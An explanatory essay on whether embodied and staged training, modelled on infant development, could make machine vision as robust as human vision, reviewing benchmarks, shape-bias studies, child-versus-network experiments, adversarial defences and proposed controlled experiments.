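# Embodied and staged training as a route to robust machine vision, and what child development says about it

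## What the robustness gap is, and what embodied and staged training mean

Machine vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make computers recognise what a picture or camera view contains. Since about 2012 its main tool has been the deep neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers whose values come from training on examples. Such networks can name the object in a clean photograph about as well as a person can, but many fail when the photograph is noisy or the object is on an unusual background, even when a person would hardly notice the change. One proposed remedy is to train machines in a way that resembles how infants learn. Infants move, reach and handle things, and their eyes, bodies and abilities change in a regular order while they learn. A machine that learned this way might see more reliably. The proposal contains two claims, that acting helps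 and that learning in stages helps, and an experiment can support either one without providing evidence about the other.

### How a static image classifier learns

A static image classifier is a network trained to name what a picture shows, using a fixed collection of labelled pictures. The collection is usually ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each picture, the network outputs a probability for every category. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and changes each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times and in random order, and nothing the network does affects which picture comes next.

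Researchers check that a network has learned more than its training pictures by testing it on pictures held back from training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the available data at random, so that both parts come from the same source. This test can detect a network that has merely memorised, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same shortcut in both parts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

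In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used at least three rules to separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It scored very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned position. Real data also let networks succeed with unintended rules. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow". A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

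Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on new pictures collected in almost the same way as the original test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old scores still indicated which models were better, but not how accurate they would be on the new set. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures, since they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. Later work found, however, that people do about equally well on both sets.

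### Measuring the gap

The robustness gap is how much more a model's accuracy falls than a person's when pictures change in ways that leave the object recognisable. In an invented example, a person correctly names the object in 98 of 100 clean pictures and 90 of 100 noisy ones, while a model does so in 94 and 60. The person's accuracy falls by 8 percentage points and the model's by 34, so the gap is 26 points.

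Some researchers use proportions instead. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, divide accuracy on distorted pictures by the same observer's accuracy on undistorted ones. In the invented case, this gives 0.92 for the person and 0.64 for the model. They needed this measure because they were testing children, and a four-year-old may be bad at recognising clocks even in undistorted pictures.

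Comparing two models brings a further difficulty, because a better model tends to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the changed pictures, yet it has lost 14 points against 5. Their solution is to ask what a model of that standard accuracy would ordinarily score after the change, and to count only the surplus:

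effective robustness = accuracy on the changed pictures − accuracy expected from the standard score

The expected value comes from a line fitted through many ordinary models. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line that Recht and colleagues report is 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model with 80% on the old test should get about 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, so their own figures would differ a little.)

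A remedy can produce a surplus and still make the model worse overall, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy on the changed pictures with the remedy minus accuracy without it. On one test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples scored an average of 6.7 points above expectation, but those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 8.5 points lower than the same network without the special training. Anyone who claims that acting or staging makes vision robust should be able to show both a surplus and positive relative robustness.

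### Robust to what?

Corruption robustness is accuracy on pictures degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each. For each kind, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that began the deep learning boom in 2012. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 no longer did better than AlexNet.

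The test is now dated for models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these models have already seen blur, noise and compression, so such distortions are no longer a distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later). They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles that are themselves pictures, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers even on those. The robustness gap therefore depends on the model and its training data, and need not apply to machine vision as a whole.

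Natural shifts are changes in viewpoint, background or camera rather than alterations to the image itself. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used wildlife cameras at twenty sites and found that animal recognition learned at a few sites carries over poorly to the rest. It also gives the example of a recogniser that finds cows on an Alpine pasture but misses them on a beach. For *ObjectNet*, researchers collected photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and object detectors performed 40–45% worse on them than on other benchmarks. Effective robustness is the natural measure for such shifts. Separate scores for corruptions and natural shifts matter because, when Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. An agent that copes with noise may still fail to recognise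 a chair from behind. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and even that failed for some models.

Shape bias instead measures how often answers follow an object's shape rather than its surface texture when the two disagree. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is the share of answers that follow shape, out of those that follow either cue. If a network sees 100 such pictures and names the shape 15 times, the texture 45 times and something else 40 times, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%. In the original test, people scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

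The calculation leaves out the 40 misses, which can mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also object that the test lets models choose only among a few categories. When models could choose from all categories, convolutional networks (the older standard design, which scans a picture with small filters) named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

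Networks' preference for texture on the original test pictures is well documented, but researchers disagree about whether networks also rely on texture in ordinary pictures. A network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend on shape otherwise. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time. They found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away but only 28% when they broke up local shape by cutting the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may destroy more of the picture. They estimated how much each alteration blurs the differences between categories, compared alterations that do equal damage,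 and found that losing texture harmed all five convolutional networks they tested more than losing local shape. Their objection is fair, but they also replaced the shuffling with a smooth warp, so some of the reversal may come from the new alteration. Their estimate of damage also rests on hand-designed features, which may not capture what a network loses.

A high shape bias is also not the same as robustness. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% and it became more accurate under most distortions, but not blur. But Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which training on repainted pictures seems to improve robustness independently of shape bias.

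An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs while a person sees little or no change. Adversarial tests measure a model's worst-case performance, whereas corruption tests measure its average performance. The tester sets a limit on the changes, for instance that no colour value may move by more than 2 steps out of 255, uses a search program to look for the most harmful change within that limit, and counts the pictures that the model still gets right. The true number may be lower, because a better search might find more errors. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, the same error signal that training uses, so a defence that scrambles this signal will stop them without removing the model's weaknesses. Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that new defences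 often fall quickly to new attacks. They also found that one defence which attackers had broken still gave substantial protection against ordinary small changes, so a defence that fails an adversarial test may still help on other tests.

### What makes a learner embodied

An embodied agent is a learner, robotic or simulated, whose actions change what it senses next. It does not need limbs. In Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways*, Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, says that "the meaning of embodiment is not the body itself" but interaction with the surroundings. A program that steers a viewpoint through a simulated kitchen is therefore embodied. A network trained on video from a camera on a toddler's head is not, because the toddler made all the choices. A program that picks which stored photograph to inspect next also qualifies, though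 only in a minimal sense.

Acting brings several things at once: more views of each object, views that connect over time, and control over which view comes next. Quanta Magazine reports an embodied agent that improved on the usual approach to object detection by nearly 12%, and any of the three could be the reason. A yoked control helps to separate them. This is a learner that receives the same sensory stream as an acting learner but does not choose the actions. If the acting learner still does better, control made the difference. (Strictly, the yoked learner should also receive a record of the actions, or else it has less information as well as less control.)

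A tie between the active learner and the yoked learner is harder to interpret, because acting might help by gathering good pictures, and the yoked learner receives the same pictures. If the two tie and both clearly outperform a static classifier, that would suggest that the benefit of acting lies in the data it collects, which someone could in principle collect in another way.

### Four things called stages

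Staged training, or multi-stage training, changes the input, the task, the body or the way of learning in a set order. These four kinds of change are different interventions, and a result for one is poor evidence for another.

Staged training can imitate the way the senses mature. A newborn sees a blurred world with weak colour, so researchers can train a network on blurred or grey pictures first and on sharp, coloured ones later. Tasks can get harder, from single objects on a plain table to a cluttered room; computer scientists call this a curriculum. A robot's body can grow, or the robot can start with some joints locked and unlock them later. The way of learning can also change, for example from self-supervised learning (predicting or matching parts of unlabelled data) to learning from rewards and then from words. Piaget's stages of child development are closest to this last kind, since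 he held that a child's way of knowing changes, not merely the difficulty of what it knows.

The important comparison for all four is with a shuffled control, a learner that receives the same material as the staged learner but in random order. Without it, we can't tell whether a network that began on blurred pictures later copes well with blur because it saw them first or simply because it saw them. Pictures are easy to shuffle. The equivalent for a growing body is to switch at random between the small and the large body. For a changing way of learning, it is to mix the methods from the start, which may be awkward but is possible.

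### The experiment that would settle it

Crossing the two controls gives four learners.

| | Stages in their set order | The same stages shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Acting learner | Chooses its actions as the stages advance | Chooses its actions as the stages come in random order |
| Yoked learner | Receives the recording of the acting, staged learner | Receives the recording of the acting, shuffled learner |

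All four learners need the same network, the same amount of data and the same total computation, including what the acting learners use to choose their actions. The shuffling has to reorder whole episodes and keep the frames within each episode in order. Otherwise it also destroys continuity over time, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of episode order. Each learner then takes every test above (corruptions, natural shifts, shape against texture, and adaptive attacks), and people are tested on the same pictures wherever a gap is to be measured.

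Four cells are necessary because acting and staging may work only in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yoked, shuffled learner has a robustness gap of 30 points, and that acting alone reduces it to 24 and staging alone to 27. If the two effects added up, the acting, staged learner would have a gap of 21. A gap of 15 would mean that each makes the other more useful, which comparing only two cells could not show.

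A static image classifier is not in the table because it does not act, pass through stages or receive a continuous stream. Comparing it with an agent that does all three is a weak experiment, because the two differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. Most of the evidence from infants, animals and machines in the sections below compares only two cells of the table. Studies of self-produced movement provide evidence about the difference between the rows, while studies of networks trained on gradually sharpening pictures provide evidence about the difference between the columns, but only for learners that do not act.

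## Children, adults and machines tested on the same pictures

Experiments that give children, adults and networks the same pictures can show how large the robustness gap is, at what age people's robustness appears, and roughly how much visual input it takes. Those answers limit what training modelled on infancy could explain. But the experiments fill none of the table's four cells. A child acts, goes through stages, touches things, hears their names and starts with an evolved brain, all at once, so nobody can credit a child's success to any one of these.

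### A noisy picture for 300 milliseconds

Huber and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and then a patch of noise covered it to cut short further processing. Participants pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet, such as a knife, a bear or a clock. To keep the youngest interested, each child chose to play a spy, a detective, a scientist or a safari guide in training, and the experimenters explained that somebody had spilled salt and pepper over the pictures.

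The "salt and pepper" noise turned up to 35% of the pixels white or black. A second group of children saw eidolons, pictures that a program smears and scrambles to increasing degrees. A third group saw pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

Children aged 4 to 6 recognised fewer pictures than adults, even without distortion. But as noise increased, their accuracy fell in about the same proportion as the adults', and the match was almost as close for eidolons. Much of the children's shortfall came from particular categories. They recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, but were almost as good as adults on aeroplanes. Huber and colleagues conclude that older children mainly know more categories, and that robustness is largely in place by the age of five. On distorted pictures, the two networks trained on ImageNet typically scored far below the human level, while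 the three trained on 14 million pictures or more sometimes scored above it.

Only three adults took part in each experiment, so "adult-like" is based on a small sample, although each person could judge hundreds of pictures. Huber and colleagues also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, which removes pictures that are hard for people but not those that are hard for networks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows how much the choice of pictures can distort a result. Earlier researchers had cropped pictures until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, people's accuracy dropped by 0.71 from one crop to the next and the machines' by only 0.14, which suggested a basic difference in how the two see. When a machine chose the crops instead, the network showed a moderately large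 drop and people a small one. Dividing by accuracy on undistorted pictures, as Huber and colleagues do, should remove some of this advantage for people, but perhaps not all.

Other research puts maturity later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites studies in which recognition under clutter, noise, abstraction or unusual lighting did not become adult-like until at least age ten. Part of the disagreement is probably about measurement, since absolute accuracy also rose with age in the Bern experiments. The task also matters. An earlier study that Huber and colleagues cite found that children's ability to tell shapes apart stopped improving by six, while their recognition of objects drawn or photographed in hard-to-decode ways kept improving until eleven. The claim that robustness is complete by five therefore holds for two kinds of distortion on a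 relative measure, and may not hold much beyond that.

### How many pictures has a child seen?

If robustness needs a huge number of pictures, young children should lack it. Huber and colleagues estimated how many pictures children have seen by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot and take in most of their information. Children aged 4 to 6 make about 2.56 fixations per second. But many fixations can show nearly the same picture, as when a child stares at a wall, so the estimate also has three lower versions. The table shows all four for a five-year-old, assuming for simplicity 12 waking hours a day, or about 79 million waking seconds in total.

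| A new picture counts as | Pictures by the age of five |
|---|---|
| Every fixation | about 200 million |
| Every second | about 79 million |
| Every eight seconds | about 10 million |
| Every minute | about 1.3 million |

The lowest figure happens to equal the size of ImageNet. Counting a network's input is also awkward, because the network may go through its collection up to 90 times, usually with small random changes to each picture. One can count either the pictures in the collection or every showing.

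On either count, children are mostly more robust for the amount of input they have had. If one counts showings and uses the two higher estimates for children, the ImageNet networks had about as much input as the 4- to 6-year-olds and were 15% to 30% less robust. SWAG, the network trained on 3.6 billion pictures, was about as accurate as 13- to 15-year-olds on the moderately and heavily distorted pictures (0.642 against 0.659). It needed 7.2 billion showings, while the teenagers had made about 779 million fixations in their lives.

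The network BiT-M weakens the pattern. It was trained on 14 million pictures, about as many as a child of six or seven has seen, and was about as robust as that child. (Huber and colleagues say that this match assumes one picture per waking second, but that rate would give the child around 100 million pictures. One every eight seconds fits better.) The match disappears if repeated showings are counted. Children's advantage in data is therefore large over some networks but absent over BiT-M when repeats are left out. The estimate also doesn't account for variety. Toddlers see very few objects of each kind, many times over, so two million of their pictures may contain far fewer different things than two million photographs from the web.

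### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

*Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024) gave slightly younger children a harder test. Each of 128 children aged 3 to 5 saw the outline of an object for between 100 and 300 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after, and then chose between two possible objects. A third of the children saw complete outlines, a third saw disrupted ones, and a third saw outlines with pieces missing. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance in every condition and at every duration. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every duration with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with disrupted outlines and only at 250 milliseconds with pieces missing.

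To test the networks, Ayzenberg and Lourenco trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, using ordinary photographs, and then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with between 5 and 300 photographs and kept the best result, which favored the networks. Even so, the networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or when the outlines had missing pieces. Networks with recurrence, in which later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones, generally did better than those without it, and networks trained on pictures repainted in varied styles did better than those trained on ordinary ones.

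The abstract of the journal version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, adds that some models did match the children, but only if they received more examples of objects than a child could experience. When the study appeared, Temple University (2025) quoted Ayzenberg as saying that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI". That describes the result well, as long as "data" means pictures. It does not mean that static training can't reach a child's level.

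The outlines may also be more familiar to children than they seem. Unlike a network trained on photographs, a four-year-old has usually spent many hours with picture books and crayons. That experience could explain part of the children's lead, and would fit the finding that repainted pictures helped the networks.

### What might give children their advantage

Huber and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell from their experiment which are correct. A child's input may be better, since it is continuous, comes from the child's own viewpoint and arrives together with touch and sound. Acting may also help, since children choose where to look and their choices tend to be informative. Or children may have evolved useful assumptions, such as that objects obey stable physical laws, in which case giving a network a child's experience would not reproduce the benefit unless the network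 also had those assumptions. Children may also rehearse what they have seen while dreaming or imagining, which would give them extra training data that the count of fixations leaves out.

This list doesn't include developmental stages, but the children's ages limit what stages could explain. If robustness to noise hardly improves in relative terms after age five, changes in thinking during the school years can't produce it, so its source must appear earlier or be present at birth. Huber and colleagues could not test children under four because they wanted the same task for every age, and they concede that four is already old for developmental research. A simpler task might work with younger children. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, a child hears the name of an object and picks it out from a few alternatives, shown in pictures that range from natural photographs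 to bare silhouettes.

### The rival route: more pictures

A simpler explanation of the robustness gap is that early networks were trained on too few pictures, with too little variety. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) provided evidence for this explanation by comparing 52 networks with 90 people. The 17 sets of pictures included sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with various amounts of noise or blur, and the people made 85,120 judgements. The networks differed in three ways that researchers hoped would narrow the gap: their design, what they learned from (labels, captions or unlabelled pictures), and the size of the training collection, from about a million pictures to about a billion.

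The size of the training set had the largest effect. Conventional networks trained on 14 to 940 million pictures were far more robust than those trained on ImageNet. Using a vision transformer, a network that compares all parts of a picture with one another, also helped. The largest one, trained on 14 million pictures, scored higher than people on average over the 17 test sets.

People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds before a mask covered it. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* explains that this makes the comparison fairer, because in that time human vision probably still runs mostly in one direction, from the eye onward, as it does in many networks. People would presumably do better with more time to look.

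In the same study, infant-like learning without labels did not by itself make networks more robust. Most of the eight self-supervised networks were no more robust than networks trained with labels. Three were clearly better on some distortions, but this advantage disappeared when Geirhos and colleagues trained ordinary labelled networks with the same random crops, colour changes and blur. The advantage had come from altering the training pictures.

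### Has the model already seen the test?

If a model has trained on most of the web, a test picture may no longer be new to it. Researchers have studied this mainly with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web to match each picture with its caption. CLIP names an object by choosing the caption that fits best. It did far better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet, but web collections contain plenty of sketches.

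Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed near copies of test sketches from a web collection of about 200 million pictures. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted everything in the web collection that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million pictures, but when they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so near copies explain about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. Removing near copies barely lowered accuracy on ObjectNet, which has odd viewpoints and backgrounds.

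However, removing near copies of a sketched dog still leaves other sketches, such as those of cats, in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images had survived the first clean-up. The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, used some of them to train a program to separate photographs from artwork, and extracted 57 million pictures that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained on these scored 17.8% on artwork, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with artwork raised the score to 40.8%.

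The second study changes the conclusion of the first, at least for artwork, because it found that most of the apparent ability to recognise objects in a new style came from having seen that style. Some learning did transfer from photographs to drawings, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given score. CLIP trained only on photographs also kept its full effective robustness on natural shifts such as ObjectNet. Variety in photographs seems to help with changes of viewpoint and background, but these studies did not remove photographs taken from odd angles, so having seen similar views may explain that too.

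Earlier exposure is a less convincing explanation for the best models' success on the strange distortions of Li and colleagues, which are unlikely to be common on the web. Having seen a style before also doesn't disqualify a remedy, since a kitchen robot needs to recognise a cup whether or not its training included similar ones. But if a remedy depends on exposure, a static collection has to contain roughly the right kinds of picture, while the hope is that acting agents would find what they need on their own. People have earlier exposure too, as the picture books show.

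### What is left of the gap

The best static models are now as robust as people at naming common objects at a glance in distorted photographs. People and networks still differ in which pictures they get wrong, how they use shape, and how they handle unusual views.

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they are right and wrong on the same ones more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

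error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Children tend to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults, while networks tend to fail on others. Huber and colleagues measured consistency, or agreement beyond chance, on noisy pictures and found an average of 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. If two observers each got 80% of pictures right, they would by chance both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, an expected agreement of 68%. At that accuracy, the measured consistency would mean agreement on about 80% of pictures between age groups and 72% between people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues had already found this difference between people and machines. It narrowed on some of their picture sets, but not all, when training collections grew.

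People's errors might differ from machines' because of memory or second thoughts after the picture has gone, even if the first stages of seeing are alike. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined this possibility and concluded the opposite.

Shape bias was between 0.88 and 0.97 in all age groups of the Bern study, higher than in even the network trained on 3.6 billion pictures. That network dates from 2022, and several kinds of training have since moved networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift when small networks learn with help from language. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes models that learn to produce pictures as leaning much more towards shape than conventional networks, with large differences from one object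 to another. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead trains networks on pictures that change to match an infant's maturing vision. A further flaw in the test makes exact percentages doubtful. Kim and colleagues point out that in some pictures the "texture" carries recognisable outlines of the object it came from, so a network that follows texture may be following a second shape.

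Viewpoint is a more practical weakness. Three studies cited in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* report that even state-of-the-art methods make surprising mistakes when an object appears from an unusual angle. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* investigates why by adding inner contours and shading to pictures. For people, the benefit of these cues depends on whether the view is usual, which suggests that people build up a sense of the object's volume. A network that benefited equally in usual and unusual views would probably not be building up such a sense. This is the most promising part of the gap for embodied training, because an agent that walks round a chair also sees it from behind.

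Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are now the more usual way to use machine vision, but their robustness is harder to interpret. *BRUCE* (2026) tested such models on science questions with damaged pictures. The most robust were InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, although the first has about a ninth as many parameters as the second. On one set of chemistry questions, GPT-4.1 did well with intact pictures but was fragile when part of the picture was missing, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had trouble with both the chemistry and the missing parts. These results do not measure the robustness gap, because a model can answer wrongly either because it doesn't know the chemistry or because it misreads the picture. They do suggest that larger models are not always more robust, and that coping with damage across a whole picture is a different skill from coping with a missing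 part.

### Pictures altered on purpose

More data has not closed the gap for adversarial examples in the same way. The main defence is adversarial training, which searches at each step for changes to the training pictures that fool the network, as an attacker would, and teaches the network to name the altered pictures correctly. The search multiplies the computation needed for training several times, and the method protects mainly against the kind of change the search was allowed to make.

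Adversarial training can also make networks worse at handling some image changes. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 with different degrees of adversarial training. Versions with more of this training had a higher shape bias, closer to people's than that of nearly all the other networks. But they were also more vulnerable to random noise and similar damage, and turning the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

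Adversarial training improves with scale, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best network got about 74% of the attacked pictures right. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that approaching this ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. They also showed attacked pictures to a small number of people and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because some attacks change a tiny picture so much that it no longer shows the original object. The fair target is therefore about 90%, roughly 16 points above the best network's score.

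In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) roughly imitated the eye's many small movements by giving a network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions. They combined the predictions of several of the network's layers in a way that kept any one layer from dominating. Without adversarial training, the network appeared about as robust on CIFAR-10 as the best adversarially trained ones. When they searched for changes to a picture that would make the network assign it to a different category, the changes looked like the new category to people, which seemed to show that the network had learned to see more as people do.

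In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then tested the defence with adaptive attacks. They found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions had scrambled the gradient. When they designed attacks to account for this, most of the reported robustness disappeared. The human-looking changes were real, but they were poor evidence that the network was hard to fool.

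## The theoretical case for acting and for learning in stages

Embodied and staged training might make vision more robust through six mechanisms. Four concern acting: a learner that moves things breaks accidental links between an object and its surroundings, sees each object from many sides, can look for what it doesn't yet know, and learns from the consequences of its mistakes. The fifth concerns stages, since easy or coarse input at the start may steer learning towards features that hold generally. The sixth is continual learning, which might let a learner repair its own failures after deployment. Any of these could be right while the others are wrong, and each would make vision robust to different things.

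### Six lessons from babies

Smith and Gasser (2005), in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, set out most of this argument as advice to people who build intelligent machines. Smith is a psychologist and Gasser a computer scientist. They start from the idea that intelligence emerges when an agent interacts with the world through its senses and movements, and they draw six lessons from babies:

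1. Use several senses at once. When a baby turns an apple, its look and its feel change at the same moment, so sight and touch can teach each other.
2. Develop incrementally. Babies look and listen before they reach, and reach before they walk, and every new ability changes what they experience.
3. Live in a physical world. People don't need to remember details that they can simply look at again.
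4. Explore. Babies move without any goal, and in doing so they find both problems and solutions.
5. Learn among people. Parents look at an object and wave it about while they name it.
6. Learn a language, which lets children form more abstract categories.

Only Smith and Gasser's advice to develop incrementally is about stages. Even there, acting and staging are hard to separate, because a baby's input changes when the baby starts to act in a new way. Smith and Gasser cite animal experiments as evidence that order matters. Opening kittens' eyes early disrupts their sense of smell and its coordination with vision, and changing the order in which owls' hearing and sight develop makes both senses worse at locating things. These experiments show that disturbing an animal's normal order does harm, but they are weaker evidence that a machine would gain from the same order, because an animal's later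 development evolved to follow its earlier development and a network's did not.

The lesson about language may help to explain children's strong shape bias. Most of the solid things that toddlers can name belong to categories whose members share a shape. A child who has learned that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped can generalise further, to the rule that names for solid objects usually go with shape. Smith and Gasser report that teaching children these regularities helped them learn words faster. If shape bias comes from naming, acting may have little to do with it. But naming can't be the whole explanation, because static image classifiers are also trained on names and many rely more on texture than on shape.

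### A blueprint with three systems

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, proposed a design for a machine that would learn somewhat as children do. They object that engineers currently handle most of the learning process, choosing the data, deciding the order of training and starting again with new data when the model fails. The machine would do these jobs itself, using three connected systems.

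System A learns by observing, for example by predicting the next moment of a video. It scales well to huge datasets, but it can't select the data it needs next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and adjusting its actions to increase a reward. It can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts, and it needs a well-defined reward, which is rarely available in everyday life.

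System A and System B would each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the scene and predict what each action would do, so System B has fewer actions to try. System B can turn the eyes or move the body to get more informative data for System A.

System M switches the agent between observing and acting. It monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, a face looking at the agent, or low energy, and opens or closes connections in response, but doesn't process pictures or movements itself. It could cut off the senses and send stored memories to System A, roughly as happens in sleep. Dupoux and colleagues propose keeping System M fixed throughout the agent's life, as if evolution had set it. Stages would come partly from the agent's starting equipment. The researchers note that babies' blurry eyesight and limited muscle control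 already act as a kind of curriculum.

An outer search would stand in for evolution and look for a good starting state. It would create agents, let each one learn over a simulated lifetime, score that whole lifetime, and adjust the starting state of the next agents. Each simulated childhood would give the search only one data point, so the search might need millions of them. Dupoux and colleagues call their design "a blueprint" and report no trained system. Parts of the design exist separately, but they think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. The paper is therefore evidence about what a combined system would require, but it doesn't test whether such a system would see more robustly.

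### Moving objects to new backgrounds

The mechanism with the clearest logic is that action breaks accidental correlations. Suppose a learner must tell cups from bowls, and the two are equally common. Shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, because some views are ambiguous. Background gives the right answer 95% of the time, because the cups are mostly on desks and the bowls mostly in the kitchen. A learner that uses one cue should choose background. Adding shape wouldn't change its answers if the cues err independently, because background is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree.

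Now suppose that the learner can carry things, and for half of its experience it puts them on random backgrounds. The background is right 95% of the time in the ordinary half and 50% of the time in the random half:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

Shape still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so the learner should now choose it. The choice matters when the surroundings change, for instance in an office where the background matches the label only 5% of the time.

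| | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experience | 95% | 90% |
| Half of the experience on random backgrounds | 72.5% | 90% |
| Later test, with background agreeing 5% of the time | 5% | 90% |

Shape becomes a better cue than background once random backgrounds make up more than one-ninth of the learner's experience, so half is more than it needs. Adding more pictures of the same desks and kitchens, no matter how many, would leave the background rule at 95%.

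*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, can outweigh how well it predicts the label. A real network might therefore keep using an easy background that is right 72.5% of the time and neglect a difficult shape that is right 90% of the time. But in the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the shortcut became less available as its correlation with the correct label weakened. Random backgrounds might then help by making the shortcut both less accurate and less available.

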